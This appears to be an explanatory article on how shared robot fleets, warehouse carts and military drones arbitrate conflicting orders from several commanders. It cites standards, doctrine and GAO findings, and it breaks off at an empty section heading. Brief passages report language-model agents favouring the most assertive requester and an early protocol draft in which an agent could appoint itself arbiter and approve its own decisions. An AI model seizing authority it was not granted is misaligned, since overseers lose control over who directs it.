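# Whose orders a shared robot fleet should follow when its commanders disagree

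## One fleet, several people entitled to command it

A shared robot fleet is a group of vehicles, drones or other mobile robots that more than one person or organisation has a right to direct. Warehouse managers share the carts that move shelves and pallets, military units share drones, and a robotaxi may get orders from its operating company, its passenger and a police officer at the same time. When the fleet can carry out all its orders, sharing it is a scheduling problem. When it cannot, it needs an arbitration rule, which determines what the robots do when valid orders conflict. In practice every shared fleet has such a rule, because the robots will do something, but it is often a default software setting that nobody chose.

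### From an order to a moving robot

People who direct a fleet rarely steer individual robots. They send orders to a fleet controller, the software that turns orders into tasks and routes. Suppose a manager wants forty parcels at dock 2 before the noon truck leaves. The controller first breaks this order into tasks. *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control to Manage Fleets* (2025) describes a system in which a task is a place that one vehicle must visit exactly once to pick up or deliver something, with an earliest time, a latest time and a list of tasks that must come first. The controller then assigns each task to a robot. The review *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025) says this involves considering at least whether the robot can do the task and what resources it would use. Finally, the controller plans routes and has to deal with the traffic problems they create,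 such as two robots getting stuck when they meet head-on in a narrow aisle.

The last step, handing the route to the robot, limits what any later override can achieve. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary standard from the German car and machinery industries better known as VDA 5050, represents a route as points and the stretches between them. The controller releases the first part, called the base, and holds back the rest, called the horizon. A robot drives to the end of its base and stops there unless the controller has released more. The controller can freely rewrite the horizon but not the base, because wireless messages get lost and it has to assume that the robot has already driven that part. A cancel command exists, but the standard treats it as unreliable for the same reason, and a robot that loses its connection carries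 on to the last released point. A manager with the better claim to a robot can therefore be too late, so conflicts are much easier to settle before the controller releases the route.

The same standard lets charging orders interrupt transport orders, but it does not rank orders beyond that. Its scope excludes prioritisation in traffic and the allocation of responsibilities among operators, integrators, manufacturers and suppliers of fleet control. These limits are reasonable for a messaging standard. But VDA (2026) promotes the interface as a way to run robots from different makers under a single control system, and whoever sets up that system still has to decide whose transport goes first.

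Orders can clash even when one person gives them all. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) examines a system that turns an operator's command into a plan, checks the plan and passes it to a path planner. Three recorded plans sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot already had. Both assignments were valid under the plan format. A software guard kept the pickup assigned to the robot that also had the drop-off and deleted the other robot's pickup. Checking each assignment separately would not have caught the conflict, and with several people giving orders there will be many more such conflicts.

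### Who counts as a commander

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a protocol for software agents that work for different people, defines a principal as the person, organisation or other party that an agent works for and must answer to. The same definition applies to robot fleets. A commander, whether in a warehouse or an army, is a principal who may also give the fleet orders. Some principals never give orders. For example, a company can own half the robots and leave others to run them. Many people affected by a fleet are not principals at all. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies of AI assistants, uses "non-user" for someone who does not operate a system but is affected by its actions. A worker walking through a warehouse aisle is a non-user of the fleet. The robots must not hit the worker, but the worker has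 no right to redirect them.

Anyone with the password can send a fleet an order, so being able to send one does not make someone a legitimate commander. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on conflicting instructions from several users. They used a fixed hierarchy in their tests but advise against copying it into real use. They argue that real authority should come from an explicit policy that outsiders can audit, based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest decisions. For physical fleets, the policy should also be based on law and contract.

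Ownership is the simplest case, since the company that bought the robots may direct them. The company can delegate part of that right, for example by giving a shift manager control of the robots on one floor until six o'clock. Such limits define a commander's scope of authority, which is the range of robots, places, times and kinds of order the commander controls. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) points out that a change in control authority must reach every affected robot and remain traceable to the person who approved it. A robot that misses the six o'clock handover keeps obeying the wrong manager. Authority can also come from a contract, as when a retailer that rents space in someone else's warehouse buys a fixed number of robot-hours a day. The law might let a fire officer clear the building whatever the contracts provide. Two tenants who share a lift can also each consent to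 the other holding their robots at its door.

The hard cases arise when these grounds support different people at once. If everyone answers to a single principal, that principal can settle the matter. Qian and colleagues stress that independent principals have no such person to turn to. They can agree among themselves, follow a rule they accepted beforehand, or escalate, passing the conflict to someone with authority to settle it. Even inside one company, where a director could in theory decide everything, robots get in each other's way too often for anyone to ask the director each time.

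### Four kinds of disagreement

Conflicts between orders can look alike in a log but have quite different causes. Commanders may disagree about goals, how to divide the fleet, the facts, or what is forbidden. Four of the eight conflict categories in Qian and colleagues' protocol closely match these: goal conflict, resource contention, contradictory assumptions and policy violation.

The first kind of disagreement is about goals. One manager wants the central aisle to run one way towards the loading docks, and another wants it to run towards the shelves. Both know how each direction would affect each department, so more information will not help. There is no middle option, because the aisle can run only one way at a time. They need a rule for choosing, such as a vote, a ranking of the commanders, or a formula that scores each option by its value to all of them.

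Now suppose two managers each ask for eight of the same twelve robots, and neither objects to the other's work. A rule for dividing the robots, or hours of robot time, would settle this disagreement with less waste than picking a winner.

Disagreements about facts are different again. Suppose two managers both want the parcels at the dock by noon, but one sends the robots through aisle 4 and the other diverts them, believing that a fallen pallet blocks it. Sending half the robots each way would be silly. Someone should check the aisle, or the controller should rely on whoever is better placed to know. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) examines a similar question, whether two people judge better together than one does alone when choosing which remote-controlled robot to operate. In its simulated tests, one robot had a more favourable control delay, so there was a better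 choice to find, unlike in the disagreement over the direction of the central aisle.

In the fourth case, a dispatch manager with a late truck wants full speed through an area where people pick goods by hand, but the safety lead has prohibited it. If the controller treats the ban as one more preference to weigh against the others, a late enough truck will outweigh it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a similar problem in robot arms, where safety remains "tradeable" in common motion solvers, which can allow brief violations in narrow passages to follow the commanded movement more closely. The controller should instead remove banned options before it weighs the rest. The commanders can still dispute who has the authority to impose or lift a ban.

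Real disputes mix bans, disagreements about facts, and competing preferences. A manager may demand ten robots because she expects a rush of work that a colleague does not, and the demand may fall to six once they have checked the forecast. It makes sense to apply the bans first, then check the facts, and only then choose between the preferences or divide the fleet. However, this order gives people an incentive to present their preferences as facts or safety rules.

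### Utility and Pareto improvements

Rules for choosing and dividing need some measure of what each commander wants. The usual measure is utility, a number for how much a commander values an outcome. With a single principal, as Yang and colleagues set out, the agent gives every action a utility and takes the action with the highest. With several principals, each action has several utilities, and it is no longer obvious what "highest" means. The numbers also need a zero point, which can be the outcome where the fleet sits idle. Adding up the commanders' utilities assumes that 10 for one commander is worth as much as 10 for another, which the numbers alone don't establish.

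Some changes need no arbitration because they leave at least one commander better off and none worse off. These are called Pareto improvements. Suppose a dispatch robot is crossing the building to a pickup next to a returns robot, while the returns robot is heading for a pickup next to the dispatch robot. If the two swap jobs, both managers get their goods sooner. Deleting a duplicate pickup is also a Pareto improvement if the remaining robot does the job just as well and someone has a use for the spare one. A sensible controller makes all such changes first. Once none are left, it can help one commander only by making another worse off.

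### Why the latest order should not simply win

Much robot software follows the most recent order. ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used collection of robot software, includes a standard component that allows one active goal at a time and in which "later goals preempt earlier ones", according to its documentation. A package for its successor, ROS 2, cancels the running action when a new goal arrives. In Nav2's *Navigate Through Poses*, a navigation routine for ROS 2, a new goal interrupts even an attempt to recover from a failure.

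This is right for a single commander, because the newest order is the best evidence of what that person now wants. With two commanders, it is only evidence of who sent an order last. Suppose a robot drives one metre per second between two stations 60 metres apart, and two managers take turns calling it to opposite ends every 20 seconds. It goes 20 metres one way, then 20 metres back, and delivers nothing. The manager who keeps resending the longest gets the robot. The ROS component compares the time stamps on the goals, so a computer whose clock runs fast could gain an unintended advantage.

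Letting the first order win instead does not help much. Under VDA 5050, a robot with an active order rejects a different one, reports a warning and continues. This stops new orders from displacing the current one at the robot, although the fleet controller can still cancel the first order and send the second. But it favors whoever ordered first, so a routine restocking run can hold a robot that an urgent shipment needs. The time of an order does not indicate the sender's authority or the importance of the job. The system in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) locks each robot to one operator at a time, which prevents operators from overriding each other but does not settle who should get the robot.

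Yang and colleagues warn that a language model without an explicit rule for settling conflicting orders may favour whoever words a request most assertively. Such a default can be hard to notice.

### Why orders cannot simply be averaged

Averaging the commanders' orders can turn safe orders into an unsafe one when there is a gap between the safe options, although it looks fairer because every commander has some influence on the result. Suppose a robot is approaching a pillar and must pass at least one metre to the left or right of its centre. If one commander orders it to pass two metres to the left and the other orders two metres to the right, both orders are safe, but their average sends the robot straight into the pillar.

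Unequal weights do not solve the problem. If the first commander's order has weight *w* and the second's has weight 1 − *w*, the robot passes 2 − 4*w* metres to the right of the centre, which is too close for every *w* between 0.25 and 0.75. The blend is safe only when one commander has at least three quarters of the weight, and by then the robot is passing on that commander's side anyway.

Researchers know this failure well from shared control, where a machine blends a person's steering with its own. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) reports a proof that linear blending, the weighted average of two commands, can turn two safe inputs into a collision, and that it can be very hard to predict when. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such cases by automated search. A robot arm hit an obstacle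 even with a nearly optimal human at the controls, because the human's input and the robot's sometimes pointed to opposite sides of it. These studies pair a human with a machine, but the arithmetic is the same for two humans. Linear blending is still among the most widely used methods, according to the 2026 paper on robot arms.

*Dual inputs*, from the French air accident investigators BEA, describes how two pilots gave conflicting commands to an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris in 2022. The co-pilot broke off the landing, the captain pushed the nose down against him, and both worked the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, they opposed each other with enough force to decouple the two control columns in pitch. A 777 then uses the average of the two column positions. The crew regained control and approached again without incident. An aircraft can at least fly with a halfway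 pitch command, but neither pilot was getting what he asked for, and BEA found that pilots are generally unaware of how opposing inputs affect this mechanism.

Averaging conflicting orders can work when every value between them is acceptable. If one manager wants robots to drive at 1.0 metre per second, another wants 1.4, and every speed in between is safe, then 1.2 is a good compromise. Many fleet orders can't be averaged this way. If one manager wants a robot in bay 3 and another wants it in bay 7, sending it to bay 5 gives neither manager what they wanted.

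### A warehouse with twelve robots

Most of these problems can arise at once in a small warehouse with 12 robots and three managers of equal rank, who run dispatch, restocking and returns. The warehouse also has a safety lead with a veto, who can stop any robot or forbid an action but cannot send a robot anywhere else.

The managers must agree on one of three traffic plans, X, Y or Z. Each plan sets the movement rules for the whole floor, such as which aisles are one-way and which areas are closed, so the fleet can run only one at a time. The managers' utilities, with an idle fleet at 0, are as follows:

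| Traffic plan | Dispatch | Restocking | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The managers also want robots of their own, with 3 for dispatch, 5 for restocking and 10 for returns. That adds up to 18 robots, but the fleet has only 12.

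## How armed forces decide who commands shared drones

Armed forces have argued over shared aircraft since the early days of air power, and their usual answer is unity of command. Under this principle, all forces working towards one purpose answer to one commander with enough authority to direct them. The commander can delegate nearly everything, as long as any two subordinates who disagree have a common superior. This gives a simple arbitration rule in which the nearest common superior decides and both subordinates obey.

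### Splitting authority over one drone

A drone unit needs someone to choose what its aircraft look at and someone to train and pay its crews. US joint doctrine, the guidance that the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish for all the services, lets different people hold these powers. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a crew near the runway launched the Air Force's Predator drone, and another crew, often in Nevada, flew it by satellite link. The remote crew's home wing handled training and discipline, while an air operations centre in Qatar set the missions. Because the wing and the centre had authority over different things, they had little to disagree about.

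The doctrine distinguishes four main types of authority:

| Authority | Who holds it | What the holder can do with a drone unit |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | The head of a combatant command, who cannot delegate it | Organise the unit, give it missions, direct its joint training and its supplies |
| Operational control | The combatant commander, or a lower commander who receives it | Organise the unit, split it up and give it missions |
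| Tactical control | Any commander who receives it, usually for a particular mission | Direct the unit's movements and local tasks |
| Administrative control | Normally the unit's own service | Handle personnel, equipment, training and discipline |

A combatant command is a standing headquarters for a region or a worldwide function. Central Command, for example, runs US operations in the Middle East. Combatant command authority includes operational control, which includes tactical control. A brigade commander with tactical control of a unit of four drones can send them to watch a bridge, but needs operational control to break up the unit and attach two drones to a battalion.

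Administrative control runs down a separate chain, through the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. The two chains meet only at the secretary of defense. If a service wants a drone crew home for training and a combatant commander wants it to keep flying, nobody below the secretary has full authority over both.

NATO has a harder problem because its forces belong to different governments. Each government keeps what NATO calls full command and gives the alliance a lesser degree of authority. NATO also defines "operational control" more narrowly than the United States does. A NATO commander who has it can direct a unit for a mission, usually within limits of function, time or place, but cannot employ parts of the unit separately. So an American officer with US operational control of an eight-drone squadron could send two drones to each of four brigades, but a NATO commander with NATO operational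 control could not. The NATO commander would need a broader authority, called operational command, to do that. Software that stores only the label "operational control" would wrongly accept the NATO commander's order to split the squadron.

### The support relationship

A commander often needs support from a drone without needing to command it. US doctrine covers this with a support relationship, in which one commander helps another and both keep command of their own forces.

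The commanders' common superior sets up the support relationship, preferably with a written order called an establishing directive. The directive should state which forces will help, when and for how long, and what priority the job has relative to the supporting commander's other work. It should also state how far that commander may change the plan in an emergency.

The supported commander gives general direction. Unless the directive limits this power, it includes choosing and ranking the targets and setting when the support starts and how long it lasts. The supporting commander decides which aircraft to send, what tactics to use and how to communicate. A ground commander can ask for two hours of video of a crossroads starting at three o'clock, but cannot insist on a particular drone or tell the pilot how high to fly.

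The supporting commander must also find out what the supported commander needs and provide it, within existing capabilities and consistent with other assigned tasks. A reluctant air commander can nearly always point to another task. The supported commander cannot overrule this judgement, but under doctrine either commander notifies the superior who set up the relationship when the help falls short, and that superior has to find a solution.

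How closely a drone unit works with the troops it supports also depends on the type of support. In general support, the unit serves a whole division, and no brigade has priority. In direct support, it serves one named brigade and answers that brigade's requests directly.

### Two brigades and one drone

Suppose a division has two brigades, and the joint force's air commander has one long-endurance drone to spare. First Brigade wants it from two o'clock until six to watch a road before a supply convoy sets out. Second Brigade wants it from three until five for a raid 80 kilometres from that road. The drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour, so each trip between the two sites takes 40 minutes.

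Splitting the afternoon works badly. The drone has to leave the road at 2:20 to reach the raid by 3:00, and it cannot be back before 5:40. First Brigade would get 40 minutes of the four hours it wanted, and the drone would spend another 80 minutes in transit.

Both brigades should first check whether their own drones can do the job. This was the practice in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. If their own drones won't do, both requests go to the division commander, their nearest shared superior. The division commander can rank the raid above the convoy but cannot order the drone to go, because it belongs to the air commander. The division therefore sends its request up to be weighed against requests from other units. The air commander assigns the drone according to the joint force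 commander's priorities and publishes the flight in the air tasking order, the daily schedule for aircraft.

Suppose the raid gets priority and the drone goes into direct support of Second Brigade. The convoy leaves early and comes under fire at 3:30. First Brigade now has a very good claim to the drone, but the crew is taking requests from Second Brigade. If the establishing directive allows changes in an emergency, the air commander can divert the drone at once, and it will reach the convoy at 4:10. If not, someone has to call the joint force commander. GAO reports that larger drones normally served the whole theatre but could go to local units when, for example, troops came under fire.

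If the joint force commander had instead given Second Brigade tactical control of the drone, that brigade's colonel could keep it over the raid until a superior took it away. The colonel of First Brigade would have to persuade the superior to do so while the convoy was under fire. The superior makes the final decision either way, but the form of authority chosen that morning determines what the drone does until then.

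### What GAO found in 2007

By February 2007 the Defense Department had more than 3,900 unmanned aircraft, up from fewer than 50 in 2000. Most were supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and commanders were asking for more. GAO examined how the department shared out its drones and other means of surveillance.

The US Department of Defense allocated its larger surveillance aircraft in two stages. Each year, the secretary of defense decided how to divide them among the combatant commands, after a headquarters under US Strategic Command made a recommendation. Each combatant command then assigned its share to individual missions, which the military calls tasking, and ranked competing requests by its commander's priorities. GAO describes no points system or formula for comparing two requests, so the ranking seems to have depended on commanders' judgement.

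The combatant commander's priorities governed only part of the fleet. The air commander followed them when tasking the Predator. The Hunter, a smaller Army drone, was tasked by the commander of the unit that owned it, whose priorities could differ from the theatre's. Requests for most of the larger drones went into a central database, but the department had no such database for the smaller ones. That must have made it very hard to notice when a Hunter was doing something trivial while an urgent request for a Predator went unfilled.

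Nobody could see the whole fleet either. Officials at the allocating headquarters estimated they had visibility into 80 to 90 percent of the department's own surveillance assets, and less into those of allies and intelligence agencies. The air tasking order showed when and where a drone was flying, which helped keep aircraft apart, but not what the drone was looking for or why. Local units did not know what the larger drones or other units' drones were doing.

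One result was wasted flights. A defence official told GAO about an Army unit that requested video for a high-priority job and received a Predator. When it arrived, the Predator's operator realised that the unit had also sent one of its own Hunters. This is a single anecdote, and GAO does not estimate how often such duplication happened. GAO also warns that some duplication is useful, because suspects may run off in different directions and a Predator's video camera had a narrow field of view, which GAO compares to looking through a soda straw. The software guard that deleted a duplicate warehouse pickup would do harm on a mission like that.

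The air commander also missed chances to combine aircraft. For example, a manned radar plane might detect movement, and a Predator could then go and look. The air commander could arrange this with the larger aircraft but had little chance to do so with Army drones whose missions the commander did not know.

The department measured performance by comparing the number of targets it had planned to observe with the number it had covered, which does not show whether the video helped anyone. Officials pointed out that hundreds of hours of flights might contribute to a single capture, which makes it hard to credit any one flight. But units also gave little or no feedback after missions, mainly because operations moved so fast, so it was hard to check whether a drone had gone to a request that deserved it. Officials blamed unmet requests on a shortage of aircraft. GAO replied that the department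 did not know the true demand and might not be using all the aircraft it already had.

New drones could cause conflicts when they arrived unannounced. Central Command wanted 30 days' notice of any system that could send live video, but service officials told GAO that they had never heard of the requirement. Drones were crowding the same radio frequencies, so commanders had to delay some missions until the congestion cleared. In one case, the Army sent its Warrior Alpha drones elsewhere after learning from Central Command that bandwidth and parking space were short.

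The Defense Department generally agreed with GAO's recommendations. It accepted that it needed a way to see all its surveillance assets, but said small hand-launched drones could not report their positions to a common point. It agreed to set milestones for better performance measures. It only partly agreed with the recommendation on feedback, because some of its organisations already collected lessons from operations. GAO replied that those lessons were often neither immediate nor specific to a mission. The department also offered to issue a mandatory directive on advance coordination if a review showed the need. GAO doubted that a directive alone would ensure compliance, and Central Command's experience with its 30-day rule supports that doubt.

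GAO returned to the subject in November 2008 and found that the department had set up new task forces and given several organisations leading roles, but that no single body was accountable for integrating their work. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, so the 2007 findings do not show how well US forces share drones today.

### Central control or a drone for every unit

The Army and the Air Force were arguing over the same question while GAO was writing. In March 2007, General T. Michael Moseley, the Air Force chief of staff, asked the Defense Department to put the Air Force in charge of developing and buying medium- and high-altitude drones. The other services objected. That September, Deputy Secretary Gordon England turned down the request and instead set up a task force to coordinate the services.

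The Air Force wanted an air commander to control these drones centrally for the whole theatre. Its main argument was that the drones were scarce. A drone that belongs to one brigade doesn't help the others when its own brigade has little use for it, and it may go home with that brigade while the war goes on. A central commander can move it to wherever it is most useful. The Air Force also worried about collisions in crowded airspace and about two services paying to develop similar aircraft.

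The Army wanted ground commanders to have their own drones. A colonel planning a raid needs to know that a drone will be available, and can rely more on one kept with the unit than on one promised by a distant headquarters with other priorities. Operators who live and train with a unit also know its plans and the terrain where it operates.

Pooling drones can reduce shortages. Suppose two brigades own one drone each, and each brigade is equally likely to need zero, one or two drones on any day, regardless of what the other needs. If they never share, a brigade is one drone short whenever it needs two, and their combined shortfall averages two-thirds of a drone a day. If they pool the drones, the average falls by a third, to four-ninths. They could also agree that each brigade gets its first drone before either gets a second, so that neither loses anything by sharing.

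But this assumes that a borrowed drone can return immediately. If it is 80 kilometres away when its owner needs it, the owner waits 40 minutes. An air commander who is using it for something important may not send it back at all. Much of the Army's case rests on these two worries. Pooling is most attractive when drones are fast, distances are short and the rules for getting a drone back are firm.

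Technology was also blurring the line between the two kinds of drone, so it was no longer possible to tell from a drone's abilities who ought to control it. The Predator could reach 26,000 feet and fly for 20 hours. The Army's planned Warrior would reach 29,000 feet and fly for 36 hours, according to specifications listed by GAO, yet the Army intended to place it in local units. The Army went ahead and put the aircraft, renamed Gray Eagle, in its divisions, while the Air Force kept central control of its own drones.

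Cheap drones weaken the case for central control of each aircraft, since a battalion with hundreds of them has little reason to borrow one. But they also increase competition for radio frequencies and airspace, which are much harder to divide among units.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its drone forces again. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". The department aims to establish it by October 1, 2027, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item that retells a department release, describes it as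 a functional command under a four-star officer. A functional command covers a type of work worldwide rather than a region.

The head of the new command would be a combatant commander, with combatant command authority over whatever forces the secretary of defense assigned. The phrase "service-like authorities" suggests the command could also buy equipment and train people, which the services normally do. US Special Operations Command already has both kinds of authority. By law, its forces carry out missions under the regional commander unless the president or the secretary directs otherwise. If the new command follows that model, it would prepare drone units and Central Command would direct them in the Middle East. If it also runs operations itself, two combatant commanders could want the same drone, and their nearest common superior would be the secretary.

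The stated mission of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command leaves unclear whether it would supply drones to other commanders or direct the drones in battle itself. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a November 30 memo under which the command would "build and sustain" unmanned capabilities and also "deliver persistent combat power". The first task is a supplier's job, but the second could mean either role.

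The memo sets deadlines of December 31 for conferring with Congress on the proposed authorities and January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander. The new command needs legislation, but the memo states that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Delegation could get the work started, but only with powers the secretary already has. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget legislation, whose passage is in doubt. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, thinks all of Hegseth's new initiatives face a long process.

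The US Army is creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. According to *Exclusive: Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026), the memo creating the command also orders planners to fit autonomous systems into at least six types of formation, including aviation, armour and sustainment. The memo extends the Army's drone specialists to all applicable units and calls for an acquisition executive for autonomy. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the vice chief of staff will set up the command and that the memo does not name its leader.

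A service command like this would normally hold administrative control, which covers organising, training and equipping. Combatant commanders would still have authority over Army drones in combat. The Army's plan is also consistent with the Army's position in the 2007 argument, since it puts autonomous systems inside ordinary formations.

It is less clear how the two new commands would fit together. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). In existing combatant commands, a component is the part that one service contributes, and its head answers to the combatant commander for operations and to the service for administration. If the Army's new command took on that role, its leader would answer to both.

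Most of what the department has announced concerns who buys drones. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which also retells a department release, describes a plan to move procurement decisions and money to frontline units. Those units could choose what to buy and still have no say over who gets a shared drone at a given time. The deadlines that Vincent reports cover guidance, career fields, legal authorities and a commander, but not who would task drones in a theatre of war.

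### Emergencies with no common boss

Civil emergencies are more like the warehouse with three equal managers. A chemical leak at a rail yard can bring in a city fire department, a county police force and a state environmental agency, none of which can give orders to the others. American agencies handle this with unified command, part of a system that California's fire services began developing after the wildfires of 1970.

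Under unified command, unlike unity of command, several commanders share authority at the top. Each agency with legal responsibility for the incident sends one, and together they agree on one set of objectives and one action plan for the next period, often 12 hours. A single operations chief carries out the plan, so every responder still reports to one supervisor. If the fire commander wants a drone watching the temperature of a tank and the police commander wants it over the evacuation route, they argue about it in the planning meeting, and the drone pilot gets instructions only from the operations side.

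This keeps the pilot out of the disagreement, but someone still has to resolve it. Each agency keeps authority over its own people and equipment, so the fire department can withdraw its drone if it dislikes the plan. When the commanders cannot agree, US response guidance normally lets the agency with primary jurisdiction over the issue decide. That works for deciding how to cool the tank, but it helps less when one drone must choose between the tank and the evacuation route, because each job belongs to a different agency. In Britain, emergency services and other responders meet in a coordinating group that has no authority to give its members orders.

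Unified command probably works as well as it does because the agencies are responding to the same emergency and expect to work together again. Competing companies with robots in the same warehouse may have less reason to give way to one another.

### Where military doctrine stops

Military doctrine settles conflicts by providing a superior who can decide, which works only if that person exists and has time to answer. Two tenants sharing a warehouse may have no common superior except a court. The three warehouse managers presumably have a director, but at two minutes per conflict, the director would need 80 minutes to settle the 40 conflicts that arise each hour.

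The director could save time by ranking the managers or their jobs in advance, as a joint force commander does when setting priorities. But doctrine contains very little guidance on how to choose the ranking. It specifies who may decide between traffic plans X, Y and Z, but not which plan that person should pick.

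## Detecting conflicting orders and stopping two people steering one robot

A superior can settle a conflict only if somebody notices it. The Army unit in GAO's report had two drones on one job, and nobody realised until the second one arrived. If every order passes through a fleet controller before a robot moves, the controller can compare the orders for conflicts and let only one person at a time command a given robot.

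### Checking an order

Suppose the dispatch manager orders robot 7 to carry a pallet to bay 3. The controller first has to establish who sent the order, usually from a password or digital certificate. The Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol (MPAC), by Qian and colleagues, requires every participant to register before sending anything else. Its stricter security settings also reject repeated messages and those with time stamps older than a set limit, for which five minutes is recommended. Without these checks, someone could record a genuine order to robot 7 and send it again an hour later.

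Next, the controller checks the sender's scope of authority. It should look this up in a policy and ignore whatever rank the sender claims. In early drafts of MPAC, a participant could appoint itself arbiter and then approve its own decisions, so the coordinating software now grants only the roles that the policy allows. The controller has to check when the robot will do the job as well as when the order arrives. If the manager's authority over robot 7 ends at six o'clock, a 20-minute order that arrives at 5:50 looks valid, but the robot would still be carrying it out after that authority had ended.

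The controller then compares the order with those already in force. It must check orders one at a time, because two conflicting orders that arrive together could otherwise both pass before either is recorded. It should also check that the situation hasn't changed since the sender last looked. In MPAC, each change to a file comes with a fingerprint of the version the agent started from, and the coordinator rejects the change if someone has altered the file since. A warehouse controller could reject an order that assumes robot 7 is empty when someone has just loaded it.

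Finally, the controller accepts the order, queues it or reports a conflict. The VDA 5050 interface has similar responses for a narrower case, when a robot asks to enter a controlled area. The controller can grant, queue or reject the request, and can revoke permission later. If no answer comes in time, the robot must stay out. Likewise, a manager who gets no answer to an order should not count on the robot coming.

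### Direct and indirect clashes

If the restocking manager sends robot 7 to bay 9 while the robot is heading for bay 3, the orders conflict directly. The controller can detect this from the orders alone, because they give one robot two destinations at the same time.

Indirect clashes occur when different robots need the same thing. Suppose dispatch's robot 7 needs a narrow aisle from 10:00 to 10:03 and restocking's robot 2 needs it from 10:02 to 10:05. Neither order mentions the aisle, so the controller can detect the clash only when it plans both routes. Most such clashes need no arbitration. If robot 2 can leave a minute later and still meet its deadline, the controller should delay it. The managers have a real conflict only if no schedule satisfies both orders. With a dozen robots there are too many schedules to try them all, so a controller will sometimes report a conflict when a longer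 search would have found a schedule that works.

Open-RMF, open-source software for coordinating robot fleets from different makers, checks for indirect clashes in advance. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, it uses a shared schedule of the robots' intended movements. When the schedule shows a future conflict, the software notifies the fleets involved and they negotiate. *The State of Open RMF*, a set of ROSCon slides, calls this process peer-to-peer and says central command is not always possible when fleets have their own management tools.

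Negotiation works well when one robot can go first, but less well when several robots have the same final destination. In *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots* (2022), a developer explains that Open-RMF was not expected to negotiate that case reliably, because the desired end state is invalid. Two robots cannot park in the same space, whatever routes they take.

A reservation system can prevent some of these clashes. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* gives the example of one robot that can charge at station 1 or station 2 and another that can use only station 2. A controller with this information can send the first robot to station 1. If the first robot's order named station 2, the two robots' orders would conflict unnecessarily. Commanders should therefore be able to ask for any suitable charger, bay or robot,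 and name a particular one only when it matters.

Detecting conflicts also depends on knowing everything a task will affect. MPAC's coordinator checks for overlaps between the resources participants declare, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss wider effects. For example, a robot turning out of aisle 4 with a long load might block the entrance to aisle 5. If the controller has reserved only aisle 4 for that robot, it won't detect a clash with another robot coming out of aisle 5.

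### Control leases

A control lease prevents direct clashes by giving one person at a time the exclusive right to command a robot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes the leases on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. An application requests the lease and gets it if no other application has it. The application then keeps sending signals to show it is still connected, and returns the lease when it finishes. Meanwhile, Spot rejects commands from other applications, although they can still view its camera images.

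If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another application can claim it. The original holder might then reconnect and keep sending commands. To guard against this, Spot gives each new lease a higher number, and every command carries its lease number. Once someone else holds lease 6, a tablet that still has lease 5 can no longer move the robot.

The expiry time determines when someone else can take over, but the robot also needs a rule for what to do until then. Suppose a lease expires after 10 seconds without contact and the robot is driving at one metre per second. If it keeps following its last command, it travels 10 metres before anyone else can claim it. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises applications to send short-duration commands and repeat them, so that the robot stops if the application fails. If each command lasted half a second, the robot would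 travel about half a metre plus its braking distance. The lease can then last longer, so an operator doesn't lose control of the robot every time the Wi-Fi drops out.

Spot also lets an application forcibly take the lease from an active holder. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human who knows what they are interrupting, but describes no check on whether that person outranks the current holder. A warehouse would need to add its own rule for who can override whom.

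Whoever takes over a robot may also take over a half-finished job. If restocking takes robot 7 while it is carrying dispatch's pallet, someone still has to deliver the pallet. MPAC handles unfinished work separately. A departing participant can withdraw its planned work, transfer it or let it expire. If a participant disappears, another can, with approval, claim its work.

Someone standing next to a robot may need to take control too. VDA defines an "intervened" mode in which a person can steer the robot by hand while it keeps its current order. The fleet controller can cancel that order or send new ones for later, but it cannot move the robot. The robot also drops its permission requests for controlled areas, even if it is inside one. The controller should therefore keep tracking the robot's position, because if it relied on those requests alone, it might treat the area as empty and send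 in another robot.

Leases do little about indirect clashes. Two operators can hold valid leases on different robots and drive them into the same narrow aisle from opposite ends.

### The study with 18 pairs of operators

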